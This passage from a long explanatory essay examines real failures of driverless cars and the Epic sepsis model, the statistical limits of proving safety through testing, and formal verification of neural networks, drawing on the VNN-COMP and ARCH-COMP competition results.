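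Waymo responded that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company stopped commercial freeway rides in every market but continued testing with specialists at the wheel. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over closed lanes but had no final remedy. A closed lane is probably as hard to specify as a pedestrian, which may be why the earlier fixes did not cover every closure.

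Waymo filed another recall the same day, over a crash on 8 May. A car had stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and the car drove off and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had a similar fault, since it discarded what it had already observed about the woman in Tempe. A test that scores each image separately would miss both faults.

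### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that uses a patient's records to score the risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

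The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, also reports that the model in the study flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and that 12% of its alerts were correct. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. In 1,000 stays, the model would flag about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases, miss the other 47, and raise about 170 false alarms.

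Epic disputed the study. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The researchers considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical use. The dispute is an example of the missing-specification problem, because a model can do well against one definition of sepsis and badly against another. The model's first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may arrive too late to help.

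Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC rose from 0.65–0.84 with the old version to 0.82–0.92 with the new one. When the alert threshold was set so that the new version flagged 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old version.

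The threshold needed to flag 60% of the sepsis cases included ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale across hospitals, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The researchers also followed Epic's recommendation to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 10–30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the most cases were excluded as a share of the total, the new version flagged 60% of the remaining cases but only about 42% of all cases.

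In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Waymo owns its cars and updated the whole fleet within two weeks of starting the school-bus fix, whereas Epic's customers choose when to update. Many health systems also install such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

### Comparing the failures

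| Case | Perception or prediction | Requirements | Fallback | Supervision and organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Detected the woman but kept changing her classification | No allowance for crossing outside a crosswalk | Withheld braking for a second | Inattentive operator, whom Uber rarely checked |
| Cruise, 2023 | Lost track of the woman | None reported | Pulled over when it should have stopped | DMV said Cruise did not disclose the dragging |
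| Waymo, school buses | Judged that it was blocking the bus | Ranked keeping clear above staying stopped | None reported | NHTSA is investigating the fix |
| Waymo, flood | Detected the water | Allowed the car to slow and continue | None reported | None reported |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Missed some closures | Ranked other hazards above closures | None reported | Incidents continued after the company resumed service |
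| Epic, first version | Missed two-thirds of cases | Disputed definition of sepsis | Relied on clinicians noticing | Many hospitals did not test it locally |

Better perception alone would not have been enough in several of these cases. The Uber car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the Waymo car in San Antonio detected the water. The division between layers is approximate for Waymo, because the company left the "cause" field blank or marked it "not reported" in all four recall reports described here in detail. The reports also don't identify which faulty components were learned.

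### From cases to rates

Published failures show how systems fail, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show how often. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes how NHTSA began its investigation after a media report and judged from the distance Waymo's cars had driven that other incidents were likely. Waymo counted 12 citations linked to the defect, while the Austin school district alone documented 19 violations, so the total depends on who was watching and what they counted. In the Epic case, the poor performance became widely known because researchers at a customer's hospital checked the scores against patient records, and a hospital that never runs such a check would have no evidence of failure to publish.

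Accident counts also need to be compared with miles driven. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but its crashes per million miles were falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but that rate doesn't include the times its cars entered construction zones, because none of those entries ended in a crash.

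A record with few serious failures can also mislead. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and none of the 37 involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

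## How much testing would be enough?

We can easily calculate a likely upper limit on the failure rate from a clean record, such as Uber's with pedestrians before the Tempe crash.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, where a trial might be a mile, an hour or a flight, and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that a system with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

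(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3 and, for small p, the bottom is almost exactly −p, so the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Conversely, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. Uber's 50,000 drives ruled out only rates above about one pedestrian collision in 17,000 drives, assuming the software stayed the same.

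In this sense, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean a 95% probability that the system is good enough, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the rule to driverless cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and the test needs about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, it would need about 435 million miles.

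Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure a failure rate accurately, and to show that a car is better than human drivers.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
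| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than this, for a car that is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect, and a car that reduced deaths by only 5% would need a test of 215 billion miles.

The aviation target is even harder to verify by testing. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without that failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need 340 years.

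### The limits of testing alone

In the early 1990s, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One was a reliability growth model, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet an aviation-style target after 23 fixes. But after each fix, the remaining faults are the ones that appear least often, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

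Testing faster than real time helps with systems that rarely receive input. If a system received one input a day and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's test would take just over a year. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would be no faster than real time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as test results come in. If the assessor starts with no opinion and the system has run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The assessor must therefore see a billion hours without failure before the odds of another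 billion are even.

A good development process adds only limited confidence in a new system. If a company's method has met the target on all of n earlier projects, an assessor with no other information should expect it to succeed on the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the new system still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining test results with evidence about the process helps, but not enough to reach the highest targets.

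In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing before service can't demonstrate the safety that avionics requires, but questions whether the software itself has to be so reliable. A software failure causes an accident only if nothing else prevents it, so the rest of the system may provide some of the required safety.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Google's fleet, from which Waymo grew, had covered only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo could drive so far because it was running a commercial service, so it gathered most of this evidence after its cars had begun carrying the public.

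| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The benchmark for human drivers comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers never report to the police.

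This last correction is a national estimate and may not fit every city, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because random variation in Waymo's count of 183 crashes leaves the reduction between about 79% and 85%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept 64 crashes, and Waymo's resulting crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

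The two studies used very different baselines. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate at 1.49 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark, because they didn't correct for unreported crashes and averaged over whole urban areas. But they also dropped minor Waymo crashes. The two studies found almost the same injury reductions, although Waymo's result relies on an estimate of unreported crashes and the IIHS result relies on the researchers' judgement. The IIHS study is not fully independent, since it used Waymo's mileage and company-written crash reports. It could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish comparable mileage.

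About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. Another objection is that average human driving is a low standard because it includes drunk drivers and old cars. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly answers this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

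For injuries on city streets, then, the evidence is strong. The effect is large, there are many crashes to count, and different methods agree.

### Deaths, new cities and new software

The IIHS data also show that 50 million miles is too few to establish much about deaths. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of fatal crashes in 50 million miles is 1.1. Waymo had none, but an average human driver would also have a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

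Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It includes them in its "serious injury or worse" category, which contains about three crashes. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If all three of Waymo's crashes were fatal, an average driver would still have about a 15% chance of having that few. If none were, an average driver would have about a 0.25% chance of doing as well, which would be strong evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower.

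Results for a new city are weak for the same reason. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. Conditions may also differ between cities. Waymo notes that the cities in its data have no appreciable snow. The data also exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven relatively little and where it has had trouble with closed lanes. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer "on a limited scale" and says that current data collection could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

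Waymo's totals also combine many software releases. This is normal in vehicle safety studies and produces larger samples, but one bad release could have little effect on the total. By Kalra and Paddock's standard of 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection, Waymo would need around 15 million miles to notice that a release had doubled its injury-crash rate. Its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so that would take weeks. Noticing a 20% increase would take about 250 million miles, nearly as many as its cars have ever driven. Waymo therefore relies on separate checks to approve each release, and uses the crash data to test those checks.

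### Making each test count for more

Most miles of driving are uneventful, so engineers can save effort by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road. Importance sampling does this without biasing the estimated failure rate. Engineers draw situations from a distribution in which dangerous ones are more common, then weight each failure by the situation's natural probability divided by its probability in the test.

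Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000. Engineers simulate 10,000 trips and include a cut-in in half of them. To correct for the extra cut-ins, they weight each of these trips by the real frequency divided by the simulated one, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If 50 of these trips end in a crash, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00002/10,000, or one crash in ten million trips. With cut-ins at their natural frequency, the engineers would have to simulate about 500 million trips to see 50 such crashes.

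The saving depends on knowing how common cut-ins are. If they are twice as common as the engineers think, the rate of cut-in crashes is also twice the estimate. The estimate also covers only the danger that the engineers chose to exaggerate. Even if the other 5,000 trips had no crashes, they would show only, by the rule of three, that other kinds of crash happen on fewer than one trip in about 1,700. That limit is 6,000 times the estimated rate of cut-in crashes.

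Adaptive stress testing searches for failures in simulation. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A search program controls disturbances such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft. It scores higher for causing a collision and for using likely disturbances, so over many runs it learns to find the most probable failures. The method assumes that the engineers have included the right disturbances and given them realistic probabilities. It gives engineers examples of failures to fix, but does not estimate how often the system will fail, and a search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe.

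A third approach is to list the situations a car may meet and test all of them. Ten features of a road scene with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations. If testers assume that no failure needs three or more features to coincide, they need only cover every pair of settings, which takes a few dozen tests. To calculate the overall risk, they multiply each scenario's failure rate by how often the scenario occurs and add the results.

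Situations missing from the list can pose more risk than all those on it. Suppose one mile in a million involves an unlisted situation, and the car causes a death in 2% of those cases. That is 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, nearly twice the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, even if the car passes every listed test. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that the field needs a firmer statistical basis for judging when to stop testing, how much risk remains, and how far to trust the simulator.

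### The gap between simulation and reality

All three methods usually rely on simulation, because engineers can't stage thousands of near-crashes on a public road. A simulator can be wrong about what the sensors would detect, how the car would move or how other people would react. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulation modeled what everyone else would have done.

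Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a related problem with data from real roads. When a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed without braking. Assessors have to simulate what would have happened to decide whether the monitor was right. Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the simulation model and may not be definitive.

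The rule of three also applies to simulators. Suppose engineers replay 300 real near-crashes and the simulator predicts every outcome correctly. It could still be wrong in up to 1% of such cases. If it missed a crash in each of those cases, the car could crash in 1% of real near-crashes and still have a perfect record in simulation. Engineers could reduce that figure only by comparing the simulator with more real events, not by running more simulations, and the most serious events are the rarest.

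### Starting from prior evidence

Littlewood and Strigini's assessor needed so much testing partly because the assessor started with no opinion about the system. A real assessor usually knows something, such as how well engineers have verified a simple emergency-braking system, but it is hard to turn that knowledge into a full prior distribution. When testing produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and an assessor who picks a curve for convenience adds unjustified assumptions.

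Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for driverless cars, the assessor states a goal ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and a confidence θ that the car already meets it. The assessor also states the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, since a tyre can burst on a car with perfect software. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After n miles with no deaths, the assessor's confidence that the death rate is below a limit p is at least:

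θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With p set to the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε to a hundredth of that, the formula gives these distances:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

A strong prior cuts the required test distance to a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, but someone has to justify that prior. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, reaching 90% confidence from past projects alone would take eight similar systems that had all met the goal. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, acknowledges that the most extreme targets would still need very strong prior beliefs.

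The saving is also easily lost. If one death occurs and the assessor has set the lowest possible rate at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the least favourable prior, any car that meets the goal is then almost perfect, and such a car would be very unlikely to have caused the death.

The method still assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that trials are independent, although assessors can test how much these assumptions matter. It also needs detailed records. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that raised two false alarms and missed two dangers in 50,000 decisions. If the log showed only that there were four failures, without their types, an assessor who tried to allow cautiously for the missing detail could still be too optimistic about the monitor.

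Salako and Muhammad also describe extensions for changed software and for gradual deployment. Evidence from an old release can count towards a new one if the assessor has reason to believe the change was an improvement. In gradual deployment, a company starts with a few cars, so that few people are at risk if the prior is wrong. It adds more cars as failure-free miles raise the predicted chance of further safe operation.

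## What can be proved about a neural network?

Testing gives an upper limit on how often a network fails. The goal of formal verification is a stronger result, a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification for every allowed input. For a neural network f, the specification consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, and the task is to show that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For a collision-avoidance network, X might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and Y every output except "no danger". X usually contains too many inputs to test one by one.

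A verification tool either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y) or runs out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claim that none exists is much harder.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each such neuron is therefore either on or off. If every neuron's state were fixed, the network would reduce to one linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. But different inputs switch on different neurons, and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Most of these patterns never occur, but a verification tool still has to rule them out.

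In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c each be 1 for true or 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only when c is true and the other two are false, and the formula 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) gives 0 in that case and 1 in every other. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal zero forces each input x between 0 and 1 to be exactly 0 or 1, because the formula is zero only at those two values. Joining many such pieces gives a network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

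NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular problems may be much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with up to 100 variables.

### Bounding and splitting

Tools avoid most of the case-by-case work by calculating approximate bounds first. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

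y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose the safety requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. It holds because y is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1. The simplest proof method to try is interval bound propagation, which passes a range through the network instead of a single number. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which would need x to be both 1 and −1.

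Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and the second outputs at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and the first outputs at most 1, so y is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, which proves the requirement.

Branch-and-bound repeats this process automatically:

1. Search for a counterexample, for instance with the methods that attackers use to fool networks.
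2. If the search finds none, calculate bounds on the output for the whole of X.
3. If the bounds are too loose, split X into smaller regions, or split on whether a particular neuron is on or off.
4. Bound each piece separately, and keep splitting those that remain unproved.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are only a few of them. An image has thousands, so tools usually split on neurons instead.

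Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. In linear bound propagation, the tool encloses each neuron's output between straight lines and tracks how those lines depend on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, so this example needs no split. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs build up from layer to layer, so some splitting is usually still necessary.

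The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the final bound, uses the information from each split when computing the bounds, and processes many pieces at once on a graphics processor. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes an addition that uses the linear bounds to remove parts of the input region that need no further work.

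### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored its advice in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score.

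These networks suit formal verification because they have few inputs, and each input has a physical meaning. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for them. One was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and they proved this for most of the networks. Another was that if the aircraft are far apart in altitude and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network must repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". They found a counterexample to this property, because for some inputs the network did neither.

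The standard version of the problem checks four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each, which makes 186 queries. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools answered all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per query. The property held in 139 queries and failed in 47. Engineers can now run the same check in commercial software, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows.

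Each of the 139 proofs covers a single piece of advice in one region of the input space and assumes the sensor readings are correct, so the proofs do not show that two aircraft will never collide. Whether a series of instructions keeps the aircraft apart also depends on how they move and what the pilot does. Not every failed property means danger. One of the ten requires only that "clear of conflict" not get the worst of the five scores for a slow and distant aircraft.

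### The annual competition

Researchers have compared their verification tools in the VNN-COMP competition every year since 2020. The organisers run each tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores zero if it runs out of time.

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 main sets of problems and nine additional ones. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021, and answered 2,575 of the 2,699 main queries (95%). NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, when there were 24 main sets, and answered 3,164 of 3,373 queries (94%). Vibecheck, a new tool, came second with a score 3% lower. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

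"Answered" does not mean "proved safe", since 1,182 of α,β-CROWN's answers in 2026 were counterexamples. Its results also varied widely between problems:

| Network (2026) | Parameters | What may vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | Position, heading and two image factors | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | Electricity demand | 62 | 6 | 1 |
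| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by 1/255 of the brightness range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | Every pixel, slightly | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel, by five different amounts | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool answered every query about VGG16, the largest network, but left more than a third unanswered for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 queries change only a few pixels, which leaves little to prove, while the transformer set excludes queries that a simpler method could already prove. The percentages therefore apply only to the submitted problems and don't predict how a tool would do on a manufacturer's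 own network.

The power-grid set is closer to an engineering requirement. Its networks predict how to set generators to meet demand, and the properties limit how far the predictions may violate physical and operating constraints, such as the capacity of a transmission line. Engineers can state these constraints exactly because they already use them to run the grid. But changes in demand do not exactly follow physical laws, so even these proofs simplify the real problem.

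### Mistakes in the tools

A verification tool is a complicated program and can be wrong. Researchers call a tool sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. In 2025, the developers of α,β-CROWN built 50 problems to test soundness, each with a hidden counterexample that made the property false. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, reported proofs for 18 of them, and NeuralSAT for 12.

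On another set of 200 image queries, a tool called NNV reported 190 proofs, but α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of the proofs conflict with a counterexample. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

In 2026 the competition's organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, one from α,β-CROWN, and none from Vibecheck or PyRAT. But they can usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, far more than any other tool. The designers of that set had removed the images they could successfully attack, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may not expose unsound tools. The competition results therefore don't show whether ACT's result is a real advance or a bug.

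Many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, and different processors may round differently. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A property proved with almost no margin might therefore not hold on the computer that runs the network in service. In the long term, the organisers aim to make tools write out each proof so that a separate program can check it.

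### Networks that control a machine

Each command a network gives a machine affects the network's next input, so a proof about the network alone does not show that the machine is safe. Closed-loop verification analyses the two together. It starts with a set of possible states of the machine and bounds the commands the network could give in them. It then uses the equations of motion to bound where the machine could be at the next control step, and repeats. If none of the resulting sets includes an unsafe state, the modelled machine stays safe for the period analysed.

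*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 problems. In one, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. Each tool proved in less than four seconds that the car behind would keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The proof covers a 20-metre range of starting positions for the front car, a one-metre range for the car behind, and a 0.2 m/s range of starting speeds for each.

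Errors in the bounds accumulate over time as well as over layers. In a spacecraft-docking problem, simulated flights appeared to obey the speed limit, but over 40 seconds CORA's bounds grew too wide to prove anything. No tool solved the problem as stated. For a small drone, a tool called CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. None of the networks in the competition had more than a thousand neurons.

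The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. Two networks steered the same simulated robot around an obstacle. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of uncertain inputs. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and two seconds to verify the second.

What can be proved also depends on how the machine is modeled. Three tools proved that a network would bring a pendulum into the required range of angles in time. A fourth, immrax, found a violation because in its model the network adjusted its command continuously, while in the other tools' model it did so every 0.05 seconds. Both results can be correct for the model used, but only one of the models can match a given machine.

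Another problem shows how a failed proof can point to a fault in the specification. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, tells pilots to climb or descend. In this problem, an aircraft starts 129–133 feet above another and is descending towards it. It must stay at least 100 feet above or below the other aircraft for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed cases with four rates of descent and two assumptions about how hard the pilot accelerates.

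| Rate of descent (feet per second) | Pilot chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot chooses the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violation |
| 25.5 | Violation | Violation |
| 28.5 | Violation | Violation |

In the last two rows, no network could have met the requirement from every starting height. For example, an aircraft 129 feet above the other and sinking at 25.5 feet per second comes within 99.5 feet of it after two seconds, even if it accelerates upwards as hard as the model allows. When the ten seconds end, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so breaking the 100-foot limit is not yet a near collision. Engineers can learn more about the network from the violation at 22.5 feet per second, because better advice could have prevented it.

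### Replacing the camera with a generative model

The controllers in those problems take a few physical measurements as input. A controller that uses a camera is harder to verify, because nobody can write down the set of images that an aircraft's camera might capture from two metres left of a taxiway's centre line.

In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues found a way around this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce a plausible camera image from the aircraft's sideways position and heading. Two further numbers stand for everything else that changes the picture. They then connected the generator to the controller and treated the pair as one network:

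position, heading and two image factors → generator → image → controller → steering command

The combined network has four inputs instead of one for every pixel, so ordinary verification tools can handle it. Katz and colleagues used this network to prove that the controller would keep the aircraft on the pavement and guide it towards the centre.

VNN-COMP uses a version of this network. Each query tests whether, for a small range of positions and headings, the steering command stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula. If it does, engineers can use the formula and its margin in place of the network when they analyse the aircraft's motion. In 2026, nine tools answered all 60 queries, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

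These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet taxiway at dusk, the proofs do not apply to one. Katz and colleagues therefore also measured how well the generator reproduced plausible images, but only on a sample. The overall claim about the aircraft depends on both the proof and this test evidence, so it is no stronger than the test evidence.

### What image proofs cover

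Most proofs about image networks are narrower still. The tool starts with one test image that the network classifies correctly, and X contains every image that differs from it by no more than ε in any pixel. The proof shows that the network gives the same answer for every image in X, so no adversarial example exists within that limit, but it does not cover other photographs.

Researchers summarise many such proofs as certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that no allowed change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specifically to make these proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, with ε set to 2, one network classified 84% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66%. With ε set to 8, the figures for a similar network were 57% and 35%. The best ordinary model classifies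 99% of unaltered images correctly.

Certified accuracy is also still a statistic about a test set, so it is as exposed to distribution shift as any other test result.

Small pixel changes don't represent well what happens on a road. When a pedestrian takes one step, many pixels can change by far more than 8, and many of the images in X are patterns of noise that no camera would record. One set of VNN-COMP problems allows for camera movement instead, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties in 2026. But the camera turns by only 0.00025 degrees or moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 30 mph travels in less than a millionth of a second.

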